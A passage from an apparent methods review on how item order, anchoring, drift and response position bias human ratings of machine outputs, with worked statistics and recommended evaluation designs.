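Each batch contained repeated items and deliberately damaged translations, which the researchers used to sort workers into good, moderate and rejected groups. These are the values of β₁:

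| Workers | Whole batch | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Rejected | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

A previous score that is 25 points higher raises a good worker's next score by less than a point and a rejected worker's by almost 5. Ordinary quality checks therefore remove much of the problem. The effect also fades as good and moderate workers get further into the batch, perhaps because they are still working out how to use the scale at the start, but it doesn't fade among rejected workers.

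The estimate of 0.030 for β₁ could be too low or too high. The measure of quality comes from workers who saw the translations in the same order, so it already contains any shift that the previous translation caused in all of them. That makes β₁ too low. But a worker who happens to be generous for ten translations in a row will give similar consecutive scores even if no translation affects the next, which makes β₁ too high.

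Mathur and colleagues also compared average scores directly. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 saw the translations in the same order. These averages are not adjusted for translation quality, so some of the gap may exist because better translations happened to follow good ones. A β₁ of 0.030 predicts a gap of only about 0.07, since the means of the top and bottom thirds of a bell curve are about 2.2 standard deviations apart. The rest of the gap could be due to chance or to a part of the effect that β₁ doesn't capture.

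#### Yes-or-no answers

The effect reverses when workers choose between two answers. The same paper covers two such tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and judging which of two events happened first. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, the logistic regression coefficient β₁ was −0.169 for the first task and −0.567 for the second. This means the odds of choosing an answer were 16% and 43% lower, respectively, if the worker had just chosen it than if they had just chosen the other one.

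This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. A rater who has approved five chatbot answers in a row may feel that a rejection is due, whatever the sixth answer is like. When workers who gave the same answer every time were included, neither effect was significant, and the effect for the order of events was positive.

In another task, workers rated news headlines from 0 to 100 for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. None of the emotions showed a significant effect. Mathur and colleagues suggest this is because six other ratings came between any two for the same emotion. If so, asking raters to score several qualities of each output gives some protection. But with only 1,000 ratings per emotion, the analysis could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.03.

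#### A test with a control group

All of these results come from reanalyses of data collected for other purposes. Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, instead ran an experiment with an unanchored group. In it, 220 professional assessors labelled web documents as bad, good or perfect matches for 400 Bing queries. The unanchored group labelled only a target document for each query. Two other groups labelled a different document for the same query first and then the target.

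Assessors who had just labelled a document "good" or "perfect" were more likely to give the target the same label than assessors who saw only the target. Those who had just labelled one "bad" were less likely to call the target bad. The evidence is strong for "good" and weaker for the other two labels. The paper reports p-values of 0.0028 for "bad" and 0.0093 for "perfect", but these fit a test with one degree of freedom, and the paper states two. With two, the p-values are about 0.012 and 0.034.

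The same assessors labelled both documents, so a lenient group could have produced some of the matching "perfect" labels without anchoring. Leniency can't easily explain why a "bad" document had the opposite effect. Shokouhi and colleagues point out that good and perfect documents are both relevant, so they resemble each other more than either resembles a bad one. This explanation fits Strack and Mussweiler's finding that comparing something with a very different item can push the estimate away from that item.

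### The first few items

A long run of similar items can have the opposite effect to a single one. In a 2013 experiment on what they called threshold priming, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues controlled the quality of the first 20 documents that assessors judged. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) reports that labels for the next 28 documents were about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale after a high-quality start than after a low-quality one.

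Shokouhi and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict their result. One document is unlikely to change an assessor's overall standard of relevance, as twenty can, but it may create an expectation that the next will be similar. If so, one excellent chatbot answer could slightly raise the score of the next answer, while a series of them could lower the scores of everything that follows.

Other evidence supports the idea that a run of similar items causes contrast. In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack found that people judged the same documents relevant 42% of the time when a program had filled the rest of the set with likely matches, and 54% of the time when it had chosen the other documents at random or because it was unsure about them. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025)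 had annotators rate how subjective texts were from 0 to 100. One annotator said afterwards that several subjective texts in a row might have led them to look for signs of objectivity, and so to rate the next texts as more objective. This is one person's guess, but it is a possible explanation for the contrast.

#### Does the first label matter?

Thomas and colleagues examined whether the first item in a session influenced later labels in routine work for Bing. They had more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 trained judges, who labelled documents for many different queries in random order. They counted a new session after any break of more than an hour. Later "bad" labels were 9% more common than usual in sessions that began with a "bad" label, and later "perfect" labels were 47% more common in sessions that began with a "perfect" one.

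These percentages probably overstate the effect, because a lenient judge is more likely both to start with "perfect" and to use it again. Judges differed a lot in leniency, with the middle half spanning 13 points on a 100-point scale and the extremes at 7 and 79.

A second analysis gives better evidence. The second label in a session was the most likely to match the first, and the chance of a match then fell until it levelled off some time after the tenth label. A judge's leniency would last for the whole session, so it can't explain the decline. The first label does seem to make later ones more like it, but only for a short while. The pictured cylinders in the survey by Schoonees and colleagues affected people's answers for roughly as long.

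#### Using the whole scale

Raters also tend to use the full scale for whatever set of items they get, which speech researchers call range-equalising bias. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from an existing test in which listeners had used a 1-to-5 scale to rate samples from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesis systems. They ran four new tests with 200 new listeners. The first test kept only the highest-rated half of the sources, the second kept the best quarter, and so on down to the top 11, five of which were recordings of human speech.

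| Sources in the test | Largest fall in a source's average score | Significant differences among the top 11 (out of 55 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | – | 2 |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 25 |

The system that fell by 1.28 points ranked last in the test with 11 sources. Its samples had not changed, but listeners no longer had anything worse to compare them with. Some of the best sources kept their scores or gained slightly, so stricter listeners can't be the whole explanation. Listeners also still chose high scores more often than low ones, rather than spreading their scores evenly over the scale, so they kept some idea of absolute quality.

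A narrow range also helps raters separate similar systems more clearly. The new tests found many more significant differences among the top 11 systems. Extra ratings don't fully explain this, because the test with 93 sources found 11 differences, compared with 2 in the original, despite having only 128 ratings per source instead of 304.

Range-equalising makes it risky to compare scores from different years. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in its original paper in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The studies differed in many ways, so the drop is only a hint of range-equalising, but a chatbot's score could also fall because its competitors have improved.

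#### Items with a right answer

Early items seem to matter less when the task doesn't require the rater to invent a standard. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a model had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and they moved the box if it was in the wrong place. In the first experiment, the model was right 60% of the time overall. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for some participants, fell from 80% to 40% for others, and stayed the same for the rest.

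People's accuracy was almost identical in the three groups (0.76, 0.76 and 0.75, where 1 is a perfect overlap with the face). The one small effect appeared when the model's box was wrong and the face was hard to find. In those cases, people who had seen most of the errors early left their box overlapping the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. In the second experiment, the model's accuracy in one session had no effect on how much people agreed with it in the next.

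This is useful evidence that order effects can be smaller than those found in search and speech, but participants were judging whether a face was in the box, which has a definite answer. Everyone also did six warm-up trials, so the experiments can't show whether order would have mattered more without them.

### Drift

In the tweet experiment by Beck and colleagues described earlier, annotators were a few percentage points less likely to label a tweet as hate speech or offensive language by the end of a batch. The 3,000 tweets came in batches with different random orders, so the order of tweets in any one batch can't explain the overall decline.

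A gradual change in standards could explain the decline just as well as fatigue. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which describes how the same data were collected, reports that annotators labelled 52% to 59% of the tweets as offensive, depending on the layout of the form. Someone who has read dozens of offensive tweets may no longer think that a mildly rude one counts.

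Two of the five layouts allow a rough test of whether fatigue caused the decline. In these, annotators went through all 50 tweets for one label and then again for the other, so fatigue should make the decline steeper on the second pass. For hate speech, the decline was steeper on the second pass, at 0.12 percentage points per tweet, against 0.03 on the first pass in the other layout. For offensive language, it was steeper on the first pass, at 0.07 against 0.02 on the second. Across all five layouts, only five of the ten declines were significant, so the data don't clearly favour either explanation.

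#### Scores can also drift upwards

In the study by Thomas and colleagues, judges' scores rose by 1.09 points per hour on a 100-point scale. Their consecutive scores also became more alike, and they spent less time on each document. The researchers think that tired judges found it easier to assume that a document was good enough than to check it thoroughly. At night, however, scores fell the longer people worked, so an evaluator can't correct for fatigue by subtracting a fixed amount per hour.

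The time of day affected scores more than the time spent in the session. Average scores ranged from 3.8 points below the overall average in the small hours to 2.7 above it during the day. A team that has one system rated overnight and another during the day could easily mistake this effect for a difference in quality.

#### Individual raters

Individual raters' accuracy can change in different ways during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each labelled 200 small images. One worker improved over the first images, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then got worse and partly recovered. The researchers picked out this worker and two others because their patterns were distinctive, so these examples don't show how common such changes are.

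Some changes in ratings happen between sessions rather than during them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled rhetorical contrasts in research papers, partly according to whether they found them annoying. One annotator labelled 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. A smooth trend line fitted through both batches would have hidden this jump.

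#### Agreement over a long project

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets over about ten weeks. The students' agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart.

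The timing is unlikely to be the only cause. The later batches took longer because they clashed with coursework and tests, so busy students labelled the tweets with long gaps late in the project. Agreement was also down to 0.80 when the gap was between one minute and one hour, and it is hard to believe that standards drift that far in a few minutes. Students who worked at the same moment may have been sitting together, although they couldn't see each other's labels in the software.

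Abdulmumin and colleagues also suspect that two of the students began labelling without reading carefully, because their runs of identical labels got longer. The average run length for the three students rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. A random sequence with the dataset's final mix of positive, negative and neutral labels would have an average run length of 1.62. A moderate increase in the share of one label would be enough to produce the longer runs, even if the students were still reading every tweet carefully.

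### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random order for each rater | Bias from a particular predecessor or opening, once scores are averaged | Noise in single ratings, drift in the overall level and the effect of the set's range |
| Discarded warm-up items | Unsettled ratings at the start | The standard that the warm-up sets, later predecessors and drift |
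| Practice examples that span the range | An extreme standard from an unlucky start | The influence of the examples and of the items that follow |
| Repeated calibration items | Nothing directly, but they reveal drift | Every effect, unless the evaluator acts on the results |
| Breaks and shorter sessions | Probably fatigue | A new settling-in period and differences between days |

#### Separate random orders

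Shuffling the items once and giving every rater the same order is common, but it doesn't let order effects average out across raters. In the data from Mathur and colleagues, single workers' scores averaged −0.09, 0.05 and 0.08 for translations that followed a low-, middling- or high-scoring one, respectively. The standard deviation of these averages, 0.074, can serve as a rough estimate of how much a translation's place in the order shifts its score. If 15 raters each have their own shuffled order, the shifts are independent and their average has a standard deviation of 0.074/√15, or about 0.019. If the raters share one order, they also share the shift, and the standard deviation stays at 0.074 however many raters there are.

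The actual averages for 15 workers with a shared order have a spread of about 0.05, so some of the offset averaged out but most of it remained. We would expect some averaging out if the offset depends partly on what each worker thought of the previous translation.

An offset of this size is small compared with ordinary disagreement between raters, but it matters more if the same system always benefits. If a form always shows the outputs of three chatbots in the order A, B, C, every output from B follows one from A, and collecting more prompts won't remove the resulting advantage or disadvantage. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by always placing a competitor's output after a bad one.

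Random order also spreads drift evenly across systems. Suppose raters become more generous by 1.09 points per hour and work for two hours. If they rate all of system A's outputs in the first hour and all of system B's in the second, B gains about a point over A. If the outputs are mixed, both systems gain the same amount on average. For this reason, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* treats comparisons between groups of items as safer than the absolute rates. In a short session, an evaluator can also partly counterbalance the order by showing each system equally often in each quarter.

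Some annotation software chooses each next item for its usefulness in training a model, rather than at random. This is convenient for the model's developer, but raters may see a long run of borderline cases.

Giving raters separate orders can also make them look less consistent, because they no longer share the same offsets. In the Estonian study, scores from different annotators correlated at only 0.53 to 0.63, and context may explain some of the disagreement. Four months later, two of the annotators re-rated 250 of the texts, most of which were chosen for large disagreements. Their scores then correlated at 0.68. Gailit and colleagues could not establish why the correlation was higher. Some improvement was likely anyway, because texts with unusually large disagreements tend to get closer scores the second time.

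Random order doesn't change which items are in the session, so if all the outputs are excellent, raters will still spread their scores out. Mixing topics may reduce comparisons between neighbouring items, and Thomas and colleagues recommend it because judges then have to judge each document more independently. But their judges already had mixed queries, and the first label still affected the next few.

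#### Warm-up items

An evaluator can discard each rater's scores for the first items in a session. The evidence suggests discarding about ten, because the first label influenced later ones for roughly that long at Bing. Ten items is a fifth of a 50-item session, so this makes more sense for longer sessions. It also doesn't remove all the bias, since in the translation data β₁ for good workers was still 0.032 in the middle third of the batch, long after the tenth item.

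The choice of warm-up items matters because raters remember them even when their scores are discarded. Twenty excellent warm-up answers would probably lower the scores of the answers that follow, as the opening documents did in the threshold-priming experiment. If every rater gets the same warm-up, they all get the same shift. That is acceptable for ranking systems in one study, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those from a study that used a different warm-up.

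#### Practice examples that span the range

Choosing warm-up items that range from very poor to excellent is safer, because raters then learn what both ends of the scale look like before any score counts. This should help most when the real items vary little in quality. Reusing these warm-up items in later studies would also give raters a common starting point when the systems being compared have changed.

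Showing raters examples won't permanently fix their standard. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment with MUSHRA listening tests in which scores changed with the share of good and bad samples, even though the degraded versions stayed the same. In the tweet experiment, annotators read a tutorial with examples of hate speech, offensive language, both and neither, but their labels still drifted. They only read the examples, and practice with feedback might have worked better.

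Practice examples also anchor ratings, especially if they come with the evaluator's scores. Showing an example scored 80 will probably cause some of the same problems as showing a scored reference.

#### Repeated calibration items

Calibration items are outputs that raters score more than once, for instance near the start and end of a session. If the second scores are consistently higher, the rater has probably become more generous. The repeats should look like any other item so raters don't give them special attention.

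Even careful raters sometimes label the same item differently when they see it again. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator gave the same label to 61 of 80 hidden repeats and the other to 67, so they changed 24% and 16% of their labels. Changes into and out of "annoying" roughly cancelled out, which points to inconsistency more than drift. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) also used duplicate documents and found a high level of inconsistency among relevance assessors, which Thomas and colleagues give as 15% to 24%, depending on the collection.

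When a rater's scores are this noisy, a few repeated items can't show whether that rater has drifted. Suppose a rater's scores for the same output have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average change over ten repeats then has a standard error of 15 × √2/√10, or about 6.7 points, so a drift of 3 points would be too small to detect. Averaged across 50 raters, the standard error falls to about 0.95 points, and the evaluator could detect a 3-point drift in the group as a whole.

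A rater may also recognise a repeated item and copy the earlier score, which hides drift. The Estonian annotators recognised some texts after four months but didn't remember their scores. They would probably have remembered more within a single session. Familiarity could also raise the scores of repeated items without any general drift. At Bing, judges gave a page about half a point more for each time they had already seen its website.

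For projects that last weeks, it is useful to repeat some items across batches. Thomas and colleagues recommend this for noticing differences between days. It won't show whether the earlier or the later standard was better.

#### Breaks

None of these studies tested breaks by giving them to some raters and not others. Thomas and colleagues suggest limiting the number of items per session, which is a reasonable precaution against fatigue. But after a long break the rater has to settle in again, and the first item of the new session can become a new anchor. A rater who stops for an hour after every ten outputs might never settle in.

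A break of a few minutes is less likely to reset the rater's standard than an overnight one, although this is a guess. After an overnight break, repeating a short version of the warm-up with the same examples would be sensible. Each day's work should also include outputs from every system, so that a rater who is stricter on one day doesn't put any system at a disadvantage.

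## Arranging two responses for comparison

A pairwise comparison has no scale, so raters can't be influenced by a slider's starting position or a reference score of 100. But they still read one response first and may judge the second against it. Suppose one response about stale bread explains the chemistry in detail, while the other covers it briefly and adds advice on storage. A rater who reads the detailed explanation first may find the other response thin, while someone who reads them in the opposite order may notice that the detailed one lacks storage advice. The two raters can then disagree about which response is better even if they have the same taste.

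Selective accessibility, one of the explanations of anchoring described earlier, still applies here because the first response can determine which qualities the rater looks for in the second. This doesn't necessarily help the first response, since the second is fresher in the rater's memory and anything it adds may look like an improvement.

### Reading order, position and clicking habits

On most screens, people read the left response first, and its button is also on the left. If that response wins too often, there are at least three possible causes: raters may compare the second response with the first, prefer whatever is on the left, or click the left button without thinking.

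Raters can also take a response's position as a sign of its quality. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), programmers who browsed several code suggestions believed that the tool had ranked them and that the top one must be closest to what they wanted. An evaluator can tell raters that the order is random, though some may not believe it.

Choosing one response can also take less effort than choosing the other. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two code completions, one above the other. They accept the top one with tab and the bottom one with shift and tab, so the top one takes one fewer key. The tool randomizes which model's completion goes on top. This keeps the difference in effort from favouring a particular model, but it doesn't show how many people took the easier option.

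To separate the effect of reading order from that of position, the software can reveal the responses one at a time and randomize which side it reveals first. Raters then read the right-hand response first about half the time. Randomizing the order of the buttons separately would show whether raters tend to click a button in a particular position, regardless of which response it selects.

### Adding order to the Bradley–Terry model

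The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength and uses the difference between two systems' strengths to predict how often one beats the other. The difference is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of winning, and positive values mean a chance above 50%.

Davidson and Beaver added an order effect in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain that it suits taste tests, where people may prefer a sample simply because they tried it first, and sports, where teams have a home advantage. With q for the difference in strength between systems A and B, the model is:

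log-odds that A wins = q + d when A comes first

log-odds that A wins = q − d when A comes second

A positive d favours the first response and a negative d the second. Suppose q = 0.2 and d = 0.3. When A comes first, its log-odds of winning are 0.5, a 62% chance. When it comes second, they are −0.1, a 47.5% chance. The average is 55%, almost exactly A's chance with no order effect.

The average is slightly closer to 50% than it should be, and the difference grows with d. With q = 1 and a very large order effect of d = 1.5, A would win 65% of the time instead of 73%. But if each order appears equally often, the better system always wins more than 50% of the time.

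The model also helps distinguish an order effect from a clicking habit. Suppose 10% of votes come from people who always click left. A's share is then 10 percentage points higher on the left than on the right, however good or bad the responses are. An order effect of 0.3 makes a difference of about 15 points when the responses are close, but only about 5 when A would otherwise win 90% of the time. A large gap between left and right on pairs with an obvious winner therefore suggests that some raters aren't reading.

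### What experiments on people have found

Direct evidence on how order affects people who judge chatbot answers is thin, and it doesn't agree on the direction.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) mainly tested models in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, but they also tested people. Each of 75 crowdworkers compared 15 pairs of answers to one question, seeing each pair in both orders. They saw a reference answer, opened answer A with a double-click, and then opened answer B.

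Koo and colleagues showed workers pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often they chose the same position both times. They report a rate of 20% of pairs for the position chosen more often, but don't say which position that was. Someone choosing at random would pick the first answer both times in 25% of pairs. A worker with no order bias who preferred one answer 72% of the time would do so in 0.72 × 0.28, or about 20%. Ordinary inconsistency would therefore produce the same result, so it can't establish an order effect. Workers may also have recognized the repeated pairs and copied their earlier choice, which would hide an order effect.

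A parallel task gives better evidence that an anchor can shift pairwise choices. Workers saw each pair of answers twice, with a made-up statement that most people preferred one answer the first time and the other answer the second time. They followed the statement both times in 47% of pairs, compared with 25% for random choices, so inconsistency alone can't explain the result.

#### Two large preference datasets

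In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of about 9,100 tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. If order caused the whole gap, d would be about −0.13. Most of the gap came from tasks in which annotators only slightly preferred one response, as we would expect from an order effect.

The gap is too large to be chance, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses, a possibility Wang and colleagues mention. The same annotators also gave Response 2 the higher helpfulness score more often than Response 1, by 39.3% to 33.9%. This doesn't settle the question, because either better responses or a bias towards the second would raise those scores.

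The larger dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) shows no such gap. The average preference over 40,476 comparisons was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.950 and a standard error of about 0.01. Order therefore made little difference on average, unless the stronger responses happened to be in the position that annotators disliked.

#### A debate with a fixed reading order

The largest apparent effect comes from a different task. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge a written debate between two language models about who committed the crime in a detective story. Judges had to read the speeches in order. They identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. If order alone caused the gap, the effect size (d) would be about 0.45.

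However, there were only four stories, and each story always had the same side speak first. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Among judges who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 29% in the hardest story to 72% in the easiest, so the gap could come from differences between the stories. Liu and colleagues say their balanced design avoids this problem, but two stories in each order are too few to rule it out. There are six ways to choose which two stories start with the right accusation, so even the most uneven split would occur by chance one time in six.

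#### Human-written answers

A natural experiment on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites avoids some of these problems. In August 2009, the sites switched from listing equally scored answers oldest first to listing them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers, so 30% is probably too high for a choice between two. An earlier study of the same change found no significant effect when it pooled all the data.

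Together, these results don't justify assuming a particular sign or size for d, so evaluators need to estimate it with their own raters and screen layout.

### Questions before the choice

The questions a form asks first can also influence a comparison. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) showed crowdworkers two outputs at a time. One group checked each output for a list of errors before giving it an overall score from 1 to 5, while another group gave only the overall score. The overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error in the group that used the checklist. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist primed people to give those errors more weight.

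This result concerns the order of the questions, not the order of the responses, and it has another possible explanation. In the checklist group, the same people provided the scores and the error marks being correlated, whereas the other group's scores were correlated with someone else's error marks. A person who dislikes an output may mark more errors in it and score it lower, even if the checklist has no effect. A cleaner test would compare both groups' scores with error marks from a third group.

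Priming is still plausible, and it matters for forms that ask for scores before a choice. In the dataset from Wang and colleagues, annotators scored both responses on several qualities before choosing between them, and the difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the choice at 0.90. Much of this correlation must be because helpful responses are better, but a rater who has just scored one response 4 and the other 3 also has a reason to choose the first. If an evaluator wants the choice to be independent evidence, one group of raters should give the scores and another should make the choices.

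### Choosing a design

#### Random sides

Randomly choosing which response comes first takes almost no effort and works well for comparing systems. Suppose A and B are compared 100 times and d = 0.3. By chance, A might come first 55 times instead of 50, which shifts its estimated advantage by about 0.03 in log-odds. The standard error from 100 votes is about 0.2, so balancing the orders exactly would help little.

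The evaluator should still record the order and estimate d. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two games built by AI agents and vote for the better one. The test randomizes the order, but its Bradley–Terry model has no order term. The model in *VisionArena* (2024) has none either. It codes the system shown first as +1 and the other as −1 and predicts whether the first one wins, so adding a constant to the regression would estimate d. Standard software, such as the package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), can also fit an order effect.

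Counting how often people choose each position can be a misleading measure of position bias. In *PerSo* (2026), human annotators judged which of two persuaders did better. The order was random, but the right answer came second in most of the cases they saw, so their preference for the second position came partly from answering correctly.

Randomizing which side each response appears on doesn't guarantee a random reading order, because users in a live chatbot comparison may start with whichever response finishes first. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's comparison site, warns that faster responses may seem more fluent or reliable. A fast model could also benefit from an order effect. If users read its response first 80% of the time and the order effect is d = 0.3, it would win about 54% of votes against an equally good but slower model, even with the sides shuffled.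 The software can prevent this by showing neither response until both are ready.

#### Showing each pair in both orders

If different raters see the same pair in opposite orders, the evaluator can estimate the order effect d without bias from better responses happening to come first more often. This requires at least two votes per pair, which leaves fewer votes for new prompts, so it makes sense to do this for a sample of pairs and randomize the order of the rest.

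Showing both orders to the same rater also reveals which of their choices are unstable. The table gives the expected outcomes for the example with q = 0.2, assuming the rater doesn't remember the first choice.

| Choices in the two orders | No order effect | d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 30% | 30% |
| B both times | 20% | 20% |
| First response both times | 25% | 33% |
| Second response both times | 25% | 18% |

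A difference between the last two rows is the sign of order bias. A high rate of inconsistent choices isn't, because about half the pairs are inconsistent in both columns. Treating inconsistent pairs as ties is reasonable, but deleting them makes A's advantage look larger, since A wins 60% of the remaining pairs compared with 55% of single votes.

As with repeated calibration items, the second showing should come much later, with other items in between.

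#### Showing responses together or in turn

When both responses are on the screen, raters can go back and forth between them. They should then rely less on the first response as a standard, because they can also check it against the second. Showing the responses one after the other lets the evaluator control the reading order but makes raters rely on memory. None of these studies compared the two displays directly.

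A sensible compromise is to reveal the responses one at a time in random order, then leave both visible while the rater chooses. This doesn't work for outputs such as games, which a rater can play only one at a time. Letting raters return to the first game would make the comparison less one-sided.

#### Requiring raters to read both

Some users of the French site may not read both responses carefully before they vote. An evaluator can disable the voting buttons until the rater has opened both responses and spent a minimum time on each. This should reduce careless clicking, but it doesn't make people pay attention or remove the effect of reading one response first. The judges in the debate study had to spend a minimum time on every speech, and the gap between speaking orders was still large, though its cause is uncertain.

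A few pairs with an obvious winner help check whether raters are paying attention to the text. Hosking and colleagues included outputs that answered a different prompt, and their raters scored these below the other output more than 97% of the time. Someone who ignored the text would fail at least half of these checks, so at most about 6% of the ratings were made without regard to the text.

#### A fixed baseline in every pair

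Some evaluators compare every system with the same baseline model instead of with each other, which makes it easy to add new systems. But if the baseline always comes first, the order effect doesn't average out. Suppose two systems are better than the baseline by 0.2 and 0.5 in log-odds, and d = 0.3. They win 47.5% and 55% of their comparisons, so their ranking is right, but the weaker one wrongly appears to be worse than the baseline. Randomizing the baseline's position fixes this.

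Comparing two similar systems through a baseline is also inefficient. If half of the votes compare A with the baseline and the other half compare B with it, the evaluator needs about four times as many votes in total to measure the difference between A and B as precisely as direct comparisons would.

A baseline that resembles some of the systems can cause another problem. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. With ties excluded, the log-odds for votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times what the Bradley–Terry model predicted. For votes between different sizes of a model, they were 1.26 times the prediction. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of non-tied votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Bakshi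 and colleagues suggest that people judge similar responses on the few details that differ.

They did not test fixed baselines, but their result suggests that a developer who uses an old model as the baseline could overestimate a new version of it. Suppose the new version and an unrelated model are both better than the baseline by 0.5 in log-odds. The unrelated model would win 62% of the time, but with a multiplier of 1.37, the new version would win 66% and appear better. Comparing the candidates directly avoids this problem, as does averaging results over several unrelated baselines.

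### Correct rankings from wrong labels

Counterbalancing corrects a ranking because the votes A gains from an order effect in one order roughly match those B gains in the other, so they cancel in the win rates. Each of these votes still remains in the data as a wrong label for its pair. With q = 0.2 and d = 0.3, at least 7 in every 100 votes go to the first response only because it came first.

The cancellation works best if d is the same for every system, but d might vary if, for instance, long responses benefit more than short ones from coming first. Butler and Whelan describe a version of the model that gives each competitor a separate strength for each position. With balanced orders, the ranking then reflects each system's average over both positions, which is usually what the evaluator wants.

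Collecting more votes on a pair doesn't correct its label if every rater sees the same order. In the example, A is the better response, but when it comes second, a single vote goes to A only 47.5% of the time. The majority of three raters favours A 46% of the time, and the majority of 101 raters only 31%. If about half of the 101 raters see each order, the majority favours A 84% of the time. Evaluators who need a correct label for each pair should vary the order between the raters of that pair, not just balance the orders across the whole dataset.

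Swapping the two responses after raters have voted doesn't correct the labels either. Wang and colleagues added swapped copies of their pairs to the training data for one type of reward model and changed the labels to match. This teaches the model not to favour a position, but if a rater chose the worse response because it came second, both copies still label it as better.

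## Testing for anchoring and correcting it

Published averages are a poor guide to how strongly a particular rating form anchors people, so a team that needs that figure has to measure it on its own form. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 effects and finds a large average of 0.825 standard deviations, but about 94% of the variation between effects reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. In the rating experiments described so far, the pull weight w ranges from about 0.08 for a slider to 0.34 for a scored reference.

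### A test with three groups

Suppose a team shows raters a suggested score next to each output. The team can measure how much the suggestion shifts ratings by randomly assigning raters to see a high suggestion, a low one or none. All three groups rate the same outputs on otherwise identical screens.

The design follows Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). In that study, as described in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 53 Berkeley students first estimated 15 uncertain quantities without seeing an anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of their answers for each quantity became its anchors. Another 103 students said whether each quantity was above or below an anchor, then estimated it. Using percentiles keeps the anchors believable and about equally extreme for every item. If an output's unanchored scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard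 deviation of 20, the anchors are about 39 and 81.

A rating team can get the percentiles from a small pilot. The main test should still include a new, randomly assigned no-anchor group, because the pilot raters may have been stricter or more lenient than those in the main test.

Raters who know that the suggestions are under test may resist them. Liu and colleagues told reviewers that the trial was about animated figures, and asked them afterwards whether they had suspected a deception. They didn't have to exclude anyone for guessing the real purpose. They also checked that the frozen graph had lowered the first scores, because otherwise the trial couldn't have revealed any anchoring. A rating team can ask its raters at the end whether they noticed the suggestions, and should then explain that the suggestions were invented.

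#### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring index divides the difference between the two groups' typical answers by the difference between the anchors:

index = (median of high group − median of low group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the medians are 64 and 57 and the anchors are 81 and 39, the index is 7/42, or about 0.17.

Under the linear model, the index equals the pull weight w because the unanchored ratings cancel out, as in the wheel of fortune calculation. This holds for both medians and averages if all raters have the same w. If some raters copy the suggestion and the rest ignore it, the two can differ a lot. With 30% copying and the bell curve above, the index is 0.30 from averages but about 0.54 from medians, so both are worth reporting. On a five-point scale, averages are better because medians move in whole points.

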